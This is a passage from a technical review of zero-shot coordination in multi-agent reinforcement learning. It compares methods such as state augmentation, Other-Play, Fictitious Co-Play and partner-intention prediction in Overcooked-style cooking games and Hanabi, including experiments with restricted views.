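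Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. To enforce this, they train each agent with a special partner. The agent is trained only to score well, while the partner adjusts its play to steer the agent towards a different convention. In Cramped Room, the resulting agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, which suggests that the kitchen allows few conventions that really conflict. This also casts doubt on Loo and colleagues' result in the same kitchen, where agents trained with their full method served 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. They count such a gap as a sign of diversity, but in this kitchen it may come from sabotage.

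Mixed-play has a further problem, which Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. If agents can signal without losing reward, they can repeat the handshake at every step and still identify their partner after a switch.

Partial observability makes switching policies mid-episode harder, because the policy that takes over needs a memory of what came before, and another policy produced part of that history. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving the policies a shared recurrent summary of the episode so far.

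### Broken exchanges after ordinary self-play

An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it learned to sabotage. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the episode when its partner comes too close. The robot may have learned this from a training objective that prioritised safety, or from one that rewarded it for lowering a stranger's score. They therefore define sabotage by what the training objective rewards.

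Ordinary self-play never inverts the score, so agents gain nothing by detecting outsiders or withholding help from them. The experiments above show that strict handshakes can arise with or without hidden information, but those experiments used training that rewards incompatibility, so they don't show that ordinary self-play produces such handshakes.

When an exchange breaks down after self-play, the agent is likely to wait for a signal, misread one or get in the way. People in Sarkar and colleagues' study complained that the self-play agent blocked them or stood idle. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), self-play agents in Cramped Room scored 18.49 with their training partners and 2.99 with ten new ones. Collisions rose by about 8% with scripted partners that could cook competently and by about 29% with partners trained to imitate recorded play.

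Lauffer and colleagues traced one such failure to their self-play agent always moving clockwise around its partner. When they paired it with an agent that had learned to go counterclockwise, each waited for the other to move out of the way, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6.

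## Telling a clash of conventions from an unfamiliar situation

The clockwise and counterclockwise cooks scored 4.6 together, and only their movements showed why. A low cross-play score can have several causes. Gessler and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Weak policies.* Training was unstable or got stuck on a mediocre solution. This usually lowers the self-play score too.
- *Brittle policies.* The agent plays well in the situations it met in training, but a new partner with slightly different movements or timing leads it into situations it has never seen.
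- *Incompatible conventions.* Each agent knows what to do, but their ways of doing it conflict.

Brittle policies need training in more of the situations that new partners create. Other-Play and off-belief learning instead address conflicting conventions, so a designer who mistakes one cause of failure for the other may choose a remedy that helps little.

### The Button Game

To show how brittleness can look like a clash, Gessler and colleagues changed the Cat and Dog game. Alice again sees the pet and Bob guesses, for 10 or −10 points, but Alice now has N buttons, numbered from 0, and Bob sees a row of 2N light bulbs. If Alice presses button a, the bulb that lights up is number

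2a + b, where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog

The bulb is a grounded signal because even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered bulbs always mean a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Alice therefore gives Bob the answer whichever button she presses.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. If Alice always presses button 3, which lights bulb 6 or 7, Bob learns what those two bulbs mean and has little reason to learn about the others. A new Alice who presses button 1 lights bulb 2 or 3, and Bob responds to those arbitrarily. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had to learn what every bulb meant, and he scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

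The average score would not distinguish this game from Cat and Dog. Suppose there are ten buttons, each Alice settles on one at random, and Bob is right half the time when he sees an unfamiliar bulb. Strangers would then average 1 point, close to the 0 that strangers average with the light in Cat and Dog. But training with a random Alice would not solve Bob's problem in Cat and Dog, where it would only teach him to bail out whenever he couldn't see the pet.

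This contrast suggests a way to separate the causes. For a set of possible partners, let J(π, p) be the score of policy π with partner p, and let

D = averageₚ [ max_π J(π, p) ] − max_π [ averageₚ J(π, p) ]

D is the average score when every partner gets an agent made for it, minus the best average that any single policy can reach with all of them. D is large if the partners' conventions conflict. If D is near zero and an agent still does badly with capable partners, the problem is its training.

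| Game | Partners | Specially made agents | Best single policy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Game | Alices who use different buttons | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cat and Dog | Two Alices with opposite light codes | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Swerving robots | One always left, one always right | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In larger games nobody knows these maximums. If an agent does nearly as well with every partner as a specialist would, D is small. If training produces no such agent, D may still be small, because training may have failed to find one.

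A drop in score after a change of partner may not show that a convention existed, although Fukushima and Puphal write that it does. In the Button Game, Bob's score drops even though he never needed a convention to read the bulbs.

### Starting from other teams' situations

Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the self-play–cross-play gap in the original Overcooked comes from poor state coverage. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by a method called state augmentation:

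1. Let the ten policies play together in every combination, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each policy by self-play, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Discard the saved states, collect new ones with the updated policies, and repeat. There are ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps. No two policies learned together, so they could not develop a common convention by practising together. The table gives average scores over 500 episodes per pairing.

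| Kitchen | Self-play, standard | Cross-play, standard | Gap | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

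In the three kitchens with a large gap, some standard pairings failed completely, but no augmented pairing did. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor state coverage and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where augmentation removed 87% of the gap. It removed 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the 118 points remained. These percentages understate the benefit because self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores more than doubled, and the augmented agents scored almost as high with unfamiliar partners (198) as the standard agents did with their own partners (214).

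Some of that improvement may have come from the agents cooking better in general. Starting from varied states helps agents discover faster routines, and some augmented agents scored about 300 in self-play. The standard agents' policies were therefore somewhat weak as well as brittle, and the experiment can't separate the effects of fixing each problem.

The policies that supplied the starting states also served as the test partners. This is reasonable for diagnosing the gap, but designers working separately could not use the method in this form.

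### What remains in Coordination Ring

Differences in skill may explain part of the remaining 71-point gap. About half of the augmented agents still scored roughly the same as the standard agents. If five agents scored 225 in self-play and five scored 313, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported 269 and 44. If a mixed pair also worked at the pace of its slower cook, cross-play would average about 245, a gap of 24 points without any clash of conventions.

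A conflict over direction probably accounts for much of the rest. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found such a conflict by comparing the choices of eight separately trained agents in the same state. When an agent stands in the bottom left corner of the ring, facing up and holding an onion, some policies favor going up, which starts a clockwise lap, while others favor going right, which starts a counterclockwise one.

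They also measured disagreement across many states, as the entropy of the agents' averaged policy minus the average entropy of their separate policies. The result is 1 bit if half the agents always go up and half always go right, and zero if every agent tosses a coin to choose between the two.

Disagreement of this kind need not hurt performance. A population of ordinary self-play agents disagreed almost as much in Cramped Room (0.261) as in Forced Coordination (0.281), yet Gessler and colleagues found a standard gap of 2 points in Cramped Room and 61 in Forced Coordination. Some of the states came from other agents' games, so an agent's choice in them may reflect unfamiliarity instead of a convention.

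State augmentation can only partly prepare an agent for a partner that walks in the opposite direction. An episode may start with two cooks face to face, but the same policy then controls both of them. The agent therefore learns to resume work with a partner like itself, but gets no practice with one that keeps trying to go the other way.

Training with such partners seems to help. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by penalising each one for approaching a randomly chosen state, so it must find another way to do the task. The main agent trains with copies of itself and with these partners, without knowing which state each partner avoids.

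| Kitchen | Self-play, standard | Cross-play, standard | Self-play, state blocking | Cross-play, state blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |

State blocking left a gap of only 17 points in Coordination Ring. This suggests that D is small there, since a cook who can see which way its partner is walking can go the same way. One policy can therefore handle both directions, even though they are incompatible as fixed habits. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, Bob has to guess before he can find out which code Alice uses.

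The size of the gap also depends on the experiment, as the standard scores in this table show. In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play agents scored about 200 with their own partners in both studies, but in cross-play they averaged 138 in Gessler and colleagues' study and 10 in Kang and colleagues'. The scores are not directly comparable because the set-ups differ, but any estimate of how much of the gap comes from state coverage still applies only to the agents that produced it.

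Kang and colleagues also tested a task where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. The agents see everything, and they can divide up the goals in 4! = 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 in cross-play. With state blocking, the scores were 982 and 957. As in the swerving game, conventions clashed even though no information was hidden. The Button Game, by contrast, hides the pet from Bob but creates no need for a convention.

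#### Varying the task instead of the partner

Changing the task can also provide state coverage. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in a game where two players have to stand on different target squares. If the targets never move, each team settles on who takes which square, and agents from different teams often choose the same one. Jha and colleagues moved the players and targets in every episode. In cross-play on a layout they had never seen, these agents reached 0.931 of the maximum reward, close to the 0.955 of an ideal player that always takes the free square.

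Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result in a similar game where both players have to go to the same goal. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Agents can therefore learn to respond to a partner by training on varied tasks, but this training doesn't always prevent conventions.

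### Beliefs outside their training range

When an agent can't see the whole state, a new partner can also lead it to false beliefs. The agent may assume the wrong policy for its partner, as when Bob interprets the light by the wrong code. In a game as large as Hanabi, agents usually estimate beliefs with a neural network, which can also fail because the history is unlike any it was trained on.

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in off-belief learning. The network that estimates hands for level 1 learns from games between random players, who score close to zero. It must then estimate hands in games between level-1 players, who score about 20 and reach positions that random players hardly ever reach.

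Training the network directly on level-1 games would teach it what level-1 players' hints mean, and off-belief learning has to leave that out. The remedy, off-team belief learning, separates the situations from the way the network interprets them:

1. Level-1 players play the actual game and determine which situations come up.
2. At each turn, the network draws a possible hand that fits the player's history.
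3. A random player makes the next move in this imagined version of the game.
4. The network learns from the imagined result.

Half of the training games follow this procedure and half are ordinary games between random players.

Cui and colleagues made the problem harder by giving teams two lives instead of three and removing a check that rejects impossible hands. The ordinary network drew a possible hand on only about 83% of turns, compared with more than 99.5% for the off-team network. A hand that contradicts the hints is impossible under any convention, so these errors must come from the network. Replacing the ordinary network with the off-team one raised the cross-play score between level-1 agents from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check in place, the score rose only from 20.17 to 21.05.

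#### Training the policy on unfamiliar games

The policy can also face unfamiliar situations, so Cui and colleagues trained off-belief agents on 3,200 recorded games by a new partner, either a bot that relies on rank hints or a bot that imitates people. The agents still interpreted every hint as if a level-3 player had given it. The recordings therefore gave them experience of new situations without teaching them the bot's conventions, so this is a fairly direct test of coverage.

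| Partner | Without recordings | With that partner's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from other seeds | 23.66 | – |
| Rank-hinting bot | 14.47 | 15.66 |
| Bot that imitates people | 16.19 | 16.64 |

The gains are small compared with their standard errors, which are about 0.6 for the rank-hinting bot and 0.2 for the imitation bot. The benefit is clearer in the number of lost games, which end because the team runs out of lives. The agents caused 25% fewer of these with the rank-hinting bot and 29% fewer with the imitation bot.

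Without the recordings, the agents scored about nine points less with the rank-hinting bot than with agents from other seeds. With the recordings, this gap shrank by only about one point. Conflicting conventions probably explain much of the rest, although 3,200 games may also be too few to cover the new situations.

### Cross-play between seeds as a test

The "strangers" in these experiments mainly came from the same program run with different seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut gives misleading results for Other-Play. They created 22 implementations that differed in details independent programmers might choose differently, such as the type of memory in the network, the number of layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They then trained eight policies to play Yokai with each implementation.

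The researchers discarded the eleven implementations that scored below 5 in self-play so that weak policies would not distort the comparison. The table gives the cross-play scores mentioned earlier for the other eleven, with confidence intervals.

| Partner's implementation | Cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 4.89 | 4.61–5.17 |
| Different | 4.85 | 4.75–4.94 |

Changing the implementation made no measurable difference. The result covers one game, one coordination method and one basic learning algorithm, and a single team made all the changes. Separate teams working from a written description might produce implementations that differ more.

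Even after the filtering, three of one implementation's eight policies were noticeably weak. If every policy plays with every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of those three, so a few failed runs can make an implementation's policies look incompatible with one another.

#### When all the seeds share a habit

Agents from different seeds can also coordinate well because they all learned the same convention. Jha and colleagues warn that if the agents from every seed happen to walk clockwise, cross-play scores will be high even though none of them can coordinate with a partner that walks the other way.

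In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in a simulated handover, where a humanoid robot takes a parcel from a partner's hand. They trained the robot and its partner together in two separate runs. A handover counted as a success if the robot ended up holding the parcel securely, without a drop or a hard collision. The table shows each pairing's success rate over 200 handovers.

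| Partner | Robot from run 1 | Robot from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| The other run's partner | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Its own partner, starting one second late | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Scripted partner | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Scripted partner, always starting at its earliest | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Scripted partner, starting early and moving fast and smoothly | 80.0% | 65.0% |

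Both robots seem able to work with strangers when each is paired with the partner from the other run, but their success rate is about a third as high with scripted partners, which start at varying times.

The cause was timing. The learned partners from every run started moving immediately and fully extended their hand after about 0.93 to 1.20 seconds. The robots had learned to take the parcel while it was still moving, about two-thirds of the way through this reach. When the first robot's own partner started late, the robot met the parcel 30 cm from the intended handover point instead of 9 cm, and the robot's hand was already partly closed.

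Khoshnazar and colleagues then trained the robots further with partners that waited a random time of up to one second before moving. The robots could not observe the delay in advance and had to watch for the movement to start. Success with the scripted partners rose to 80.5% and 80.0%, compared with 35.0% and 41.0% after the same amount of extra training without delays. The robots still succeeded in more than 90% of handovers with a prompt partner. One policy can therefore handle both prompt and late partners, so the original failure came from poor training coverage, not a real conflict. The experiments were all in simulation, and the scripted partners only approximate human behaviour.

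#### How both results can be true

Wolski and colleagues varied the program but kept the method the same. Their result supports using seeds to stand in for designers who have all agreed to use Other-Play, which is the situation zero-shot coordination describes. The scripted partners in the handover study had not learned by the robots' method, and their timing was outside the range the robots had encountered.

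The reward also explains why both handover runs developed the same habit. The robot and its partner shared most of their reward, and waiting delayed it, so every learned partner had a reason to start at once. Changing the seed changes which of several equally good conventions a run finds, such as clockwise or counterclockwise. It is unlikely to change a habit that the reward favours in every run, and a different implementation with the same reward would probably produce it too.

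Pairing agents with partners trained by other methods is a harder test. When Kang and colleagues did this, most earlier methods scored well below their cross-play scores between seeds. Another option is to change one thing about a familiar partner, as Khoshnazar and colleagues did with the delay. If the score collapses, the cause must be related to that change, whereas a new partner usually differs in many ways at once.

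## What experiments with restricted views show

Adding a delay to a familiar partner exposed the handover robots' weakness because nothing else had changed. Researchers could study partial observability the same way, by shrinking the agents' view and leaving the rest of the task alone. But they have usually changed the task too, because a smaller view alone may give agents nothing to communicate about.

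### Why a small view may not matter

OvercookedV2 can limit each cook's view to a set number of cells in every direction. Gessler and colleagues used a radius of two cells, so each cook sees a 5 × 5 window centred on itself. The window hides much of a large kitchen, but a cook can make up for most of the loss. The pots and dispensers are in the same places in every episode, so the cook can learn where they are. If it doesn't know whether a soup is ready, it can walk over and look. This partial observability isn't "meaningful" in Ellis and colleagues' sense, because the cook can find out what it needs without its partner.

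Gessler and colleagues also trained self-play agents in the five original kitchens with this window and random starting positions. These agents scored about as well as Carroll and colleagues' agents had with a full view, and sometimes better. They delivered soups even in Counter Circuit, where a cook may start far from the ingredients. In most of the kitchens both cooks share one small room, so the window hides little.

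This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the original kitchens with and without a restricted view, but the agents also had a new network with memory, which may have made up for the information the window hid. Gessler and colleagues report only self-play scores for these runs, so we can't compare cross-play scores between the restricted and full views.

### What OvercookedV2 adds

The new kitchens hide something that matters, namely which soup to cook. They combine several features:

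- *Random recipes.* The program draws a recipe at the start of each episode and can draw again after each correct delivery. The main experiments use two recipes, each with three units of a single ingredient.
- *A recipe display.* A block in the kitchen shows the current recipe, but only to a cook whose window includes it.
- *Free signals.* A cook can put an item on a counter or move in a certain way where its partner can see it.
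- *A costly button.* Pressing it shows the recipe for a set number of steps and costs the team some reward. This is a grounded signal.
- *Delivery feedback.* The kitchen can tell the cooks that they have delivered the right soup.

Gessler and colleagues used these features to build three classes of layout, each with a simple and a more complex version. In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the dish, so the task resembles Cat and Dog played repeatedly. The informed cook can use a signal that carries no penalty or press the button, which does carry one. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks get feedback on correct deliveries, which strangers could use to work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither button nor feedback, but the informed cook can show its partner the recipe by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

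The agents need to remember the recipe after they lose sight of the display, so Gessler and colleagues gave them recurrent networks. However, Tessera and colleagues found that memory did not significantly improve self-play performance in any OvercookedV2 kitchen they audited.

#### Rewards for right and wrong soups

A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook that couldn't see the recipe could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups. Gessler and colleagues state that the penalty reduces this strategy's expected total to zero.

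That would be true if every soup had an even chance of being right. But by their description, the recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so a cook that alternates always follows a wrong soup with a right one. Over a long episode, it would get two soups in three right and earn about a third as much as a cook that knew every recipe and worked at the same pace.

A cook that always makes the same soup does much worse. On average, it delivers one correct soup before a different recipe comes up. After that, every delivery loses 20 points.

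### Scores with training partners and strangers

Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods. Three have appeared already: ordinary self-play, state augmentation (which starts training episodes in situations that other runs have reached) and Other-Play. The fourth, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with partners from other runs. In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced it as a two-stage method:

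1. Train a pool of self-play agents with different seeds. Save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these copies, and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, and their earlier copies add different levels of skill. Strouse and colleagues used 32 self-play agents in a fully observable version of Overcooked. When paired with unfamiliar agents or with people, agents trained by their method scored higher than self-play agents. Leaving only fully trained agents in the pool cut deliveries with a partner that imitated people from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

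For OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues used pools of eight self-play agents with three copies of each. They trained ten agents with each of the four methods. Each table cell gives the average self-play score, then the average cross-play score.

| Layout | Self-play training | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
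| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The self-play score of about 180 in Demo Cook Wide follows from the reported gap of 140 points.

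#### What the negative scores mean

A pair of cooks that did nothing would score zero. A negative score means that the pair delivered more wrong soups than right ones, and the −55 in Grounded Coordination Simple corresponds to a difference of almost three soups per episode.

Strangers typically fail by stalling or by repeatedly delivering the wrong soup. A cook that waits for a signal it will never get loses no points, but one that acts on a misread signal loses 20 points for each wrong delivery. Because a wrong delivery leaves the recipe unchanged, the pair can repeat the mistake for the rest of the episode.

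The averages hide large differences between pairings. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the cross-play scores of self-play agents had a standard deviation of 124 points. Codes that either match or clash could produce this spread. For example, if a quarter of the pairings scored 154, as training partners do, and the rest scored −125, the mean would be −55 and the standard deviation 121. A score of −125 is plausible for a clash because, at the usual pace, a cook would score −154 if it read every signal the wrong way round and about −114 if it always made the same soup.

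Muglich and colleagues observed this kind of split when they trained five self-play agents in the same kitchen. Pairs from different runs were either highly compatible or incompatible, with few in between. Their cross-play average was 6.74 instead of −55. With so few runs, the average depends heavily on which codes the agents happen to learn.

#### Where better state coverage helps

State augmentation helped much less in most of the new kitchens than in the original ones. In Grounded Coordination Simple it raised cross-play from −55 to −17, but the standard deviation was still 115, so many pairings probably still clashed. In Grounded Coordination Ring it made almost no difference. Training on more situations doesn't teach an agent which soup an unfamiliar partner is signaling with an onion.

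The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where state augmentation raised cross-play from 36 to 112 with no real change in self-play. There, a cook that knows the recipe signals it by putting the right ingredient in the pot. It has a reason to do this whether or not its partner is watching, so agents from different runs are likely to give the same signal. They may still fail because a partner's timing or position is unfamiliar, and state augmentation addresses that problem. In Demo Cook Wide, though, it raised cross-play only from 40 to 60.

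#### What the other methods change

Other-Play raised cross-play scores in all six layouts, but only to between −11 and 62. It swapped the two ingredients at random for each agent during training. This discourages a code in which an onion on the counter means tomato soup and a bare counter means onion soup. But it doesn't favor putting out the ingredient that the soup needs over putting out the other one, because both rules treat the two ingredients alike. If a cook follows one rule and its partner expects the other, they will get every soup wrong.

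In Grounded Coordination Ring, Other-Play also reduced the standard deviation of the cross-play scores from 75 to 21 while the average stayed near zero. Most of the Other-Play pairs must have delivered few soups, or about as many wrong ones as right ones.

Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive cross-play average in every layout. The gaps between its self-play and cross-play scores are small mainly because its self-play scores are low. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the pools were too small, and that a copy of the agent may be an unfamiliar partner, since each agent trained only with the frozen pool. Even the method's best cross-play score, 46, doesn't prove that the cooks communicated, because a cook in that kitchen could score about as much by ignoring its partner and alternating between soups at the usual pace.

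The methods also differed in other training settings. Self-play and state augmentation used an entropy coefficient of 0.01, Other-Play 0.02 and Fictitious Co-Play 0.04. Other-Play also trained for 50 million steps instead of 30 million. Forkel and colleagues found that entropy alone can greatly improve cross-play in the original kitchens, so some of Other-Play's advantage may have come from these settings. State augmentation used the same settings as self-play, so the comparison between those two is less confounded.

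More entropy might also lead agents to use the button, but probably only if the penalty for using it is small. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of Cat and Dog with a 3-point penalty for revealing the pet, and a high enough entropy coefficient led agents to reveal it. When the penalty was 8 points, Alice bailed out for 1 point instead, although revealing the pet to a competent Bob would have earned 2. During training, Bob's guesses were too erratic to make revealing the pet worth the penalty.

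Gessler and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, but they expected it to do well in Grounded Coordination by using the button, and to struggle in the Test-Time layouts, which have no grounded way to communicate the recipe.

### When the partner disappears from view

In OvercookedV2, the most important hidden fact is the recipe, whereas *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents lose sight of each other. In Hanabi, the rules determine what each player can't see, and everyone sees every move. In a kitchen with restricted views, a cook can miss much of what its partner does, because what it sees depends on where both cooks are standing.

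Their main test, Burrito-PO, is a cooking game in which each player sees only a 7 × 7 window. Players chop and cook ingredients, assemble burritos and wash plates. They also built Overcooked-PO, a version of Counter Circuit with a 5 × 5 window, onions and tomatoes, and three recipes.

#### Different behaviours that look alike

Yang and colleagues build on methods that generate partners for the main agent to train with. A network called a variational autoencoder compresses a recording of an agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers, which its decoder can turn back into behaviour. Choosing new numbers produces new partners. One method, GAMMA, samples the numbers at random. Another, GOAT, searches for partners that cooperate well with themselves but badly with the main agent.

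Restricted views make the recordings ambiguous. A cook standing still beside a counter may be waiting for rice from its partner or keeping out of the partner's way. If the partner is outside the cook's window, the recording looks the same in both cases. The network may then give different behaviours nearly the same numbers, which would make the partners it generates less varied.

The remedy is to train two networks. The teacher sees everything that falls within either agent's window, while the student sees only one agent's window. The student learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour and also to match the teacher's description of it, by minimising

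L = L_VAE + 10 × KL(q_T ‖ q_S)

L_VAE is the usual training loss of a variational autoencoder. The distributions q_T and q_S are the teacher's and student's estimates of the numbers that describe the behaviour, and KL measures how much they differ. After training, the student's decoder generates partners that act on restricted views.

#### Beliefs about where the partner is and what it will do

The main agent also has to act while its partner is out of sight. Yang and colleagues give it a separate recurrent network that forms two kinds of belief from the agent's own observations:

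- *Location.* This belief gives the probability that the partner is in each 2 × 2 area of the kitchen now, and in 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Its training target combines the partner's true position with the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it. If the partner has been missing for more than 50 steps, a uniform spread over the kitchen replaces those places.
- *Behaviour.* One part predicts the partner's actions over the next nine steps, and another predicts its general tendencies after that.

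The simulator supplies the partner's true positions and actions as training labels, but the agent cannot access them during play. The network also sends the policy a measure of how uncertain the current location is. Yang and colleagues call the complete method PIP, short for Predicting Intention of Partner.

#### Results with unfamiliar partners

Yang and colleagues created test partners by rewarding or penalising agents for particular jobs, such as washing plates or grilling. They chose 12 varied partners for each kitchen and kept them out of the main agents' training. The table gives average scores in Burrito-PO.

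| Method | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 141.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 | 48.3 |
| Expected return symmetries | 101.0 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 48.9 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 57.7 | 19.8 | 48.5 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 61.5 | 19.0 | 77.3 |
| PIP | 249.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 125.8 |

Two other methods never ranked higher than third. PIP's lead is large in Open and Ring, but Forced Coordination is nearly a tie, since PIP's average there has a standard error of 8.9. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gain in Ring to its narrow loop, which limits where an unseen partner can have gone. The method based on expected return symmetries may have been at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues ran it with fewer policies than Muglich and colleagues used.

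In Overcooked-PO, PIP scored 402.3, compared with 349.6 for GAMMA and 325.9 for GOAT. It also led in a mining game where each player earns 8 points for a piece of gold if both mine it within three steps. A player can also collect iron without the other's help for 1 point.

Unlike those in OvercookedV2, these tests use partners that vary mainly in which jobs they prefer, and no cook has exclusive access to a recipe. The scores therefore show how well agents adapt to a partner's habits under restricted views, but give little evidence of whether they can cope with a stranger's private code.

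PIP also did best with human partners. Sixty-six people played a two-minute game of Burrito-PO with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. Their view was restricted, like the agents'. They averaged 476.0 points with PIP, 370.4 with GOAT and 355.7 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 ranked PIP the easiest to work with.

#### How much the beliefs contribute

Further tests in Open measured the effect of each part of the method. GAMMA, the starting point, scored 163.3. Adding only the improved partner generator raised the score to 181.6, adding only the two beliefs raised it to 183.1, and adding both raised it to 249.0. The beliefs added about 20 points with the original generator and 67 with the better one. They may be more useful when the agent has trained with partners whose behaviour really varies.

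A larger network doesn't explain the gain. Giving GAMMA about as many parameters as PIP lowered its score to 145.8. Training GAMMA's existing network to predict the partner's position and action lowered it to 88.7. The prediction task may have competed with the main task for the same network, whereas PIP uses a separate network for its beliefs.

Yang and colleagues also switched off the belief signal in a trained PIP agent. This changed the agent's choice of actions little while the partner was in view, but more just after the partner disappeared. The effect shrank again after a long absence, when the beliefs had become less informative. They then sorted the test partners into four groups by how often each partner was out of sight. Switching off the signal reduced the score most in the group that was out of sight most often.

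This fits the idea that the beliefs replace missing observations, but the partners in each group may also differ in how they work. The agent had learned to rely on the signal and could not retrain without it, so the test may overstate how much a new agent would need it.

### Changing only the size of the window

Before choosing a 7 × 7 window, Yang and colleagues measured how often agents saw each other with windows from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11. With the 3 × 3 window, the cooks in Forced Coordination never saw each other. With 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 windows, agents saw each other often in every kitchen. The agents in these measurements played with partners trained by the same method. Yang and colleagues report no scores for window sizes other than 7 × 7.

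An experiment in Open compared the 7 × 7 window with a full view. The test partners were the same in both cases and always had restricted views.

| Method | 7 × 7 window | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 143.3 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 103.0 |
| PIP | 249.0 | 256.2 |

Seeing the whole kitchen made no clear difference to PIP and apparently hurt the other two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the main agent's view, though, because its training partners also had a full view. A cook with a restricted view may stop to search for its partner, and an agent trained only with full-view cooks would not have encountered this in training. The window also hides less in Open than in the other kitchens.

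In another test, Yang and colleagues changed only what a trained PIP agent saw. When they blacked out its whole view on a random 20% of steps, its score with the same unfamiliar partners fell from 249.0 to 207.1. The test measures how well the agent tolerates a faulty sensor, but an agent trained with a smaller window might have developed different habits.

Other researchers have varied the viewing distance during training, but tested agents only with their training partners. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that seeing further can make learning harder. In one StarCraft scenario, the win rate fell from 45% to 23% and then 12% as the sight range increased from 9 to 15 and then 21. In a food-collecting game on a 10 × 10 grid, agents that could see six cells away collected 97% of the food, while agents that saw the whole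 grid collected 77%. They attribute this to the large amount of irrelevant information in a wide view.

The effect depends on the task. On another StarCraft map, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) reports win rates of 39% with a sight range of 5 and 63% with a range of 10. The longer range also helped in three altered versions of the scenario, but these tested the same team in new conditions and did not introduce new teammates.

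In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) built kitchens where an experimenter can adjust the radius of the cooks' view and its shape, from a 90° cone to a full circle. A smaller view hides objects, but the cooks always know where their teammates are.

No published study appears to have varied window size alone and measured how well separately trained agents play together. The result is hard to predict because a smaller window has two opposing effects. It gives agents more to tell each other, which could encourage private codes, but it also removes opportunities for signals and handshakes, since a cook can't see an onion left as a signal on a counter outside its window. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train agents with several window sizes in the same kitchen, keep the network and entropy coefficient fixed, and report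 both self-play and cross-play scores at each size.

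## Reaching agreement with a new partner during play

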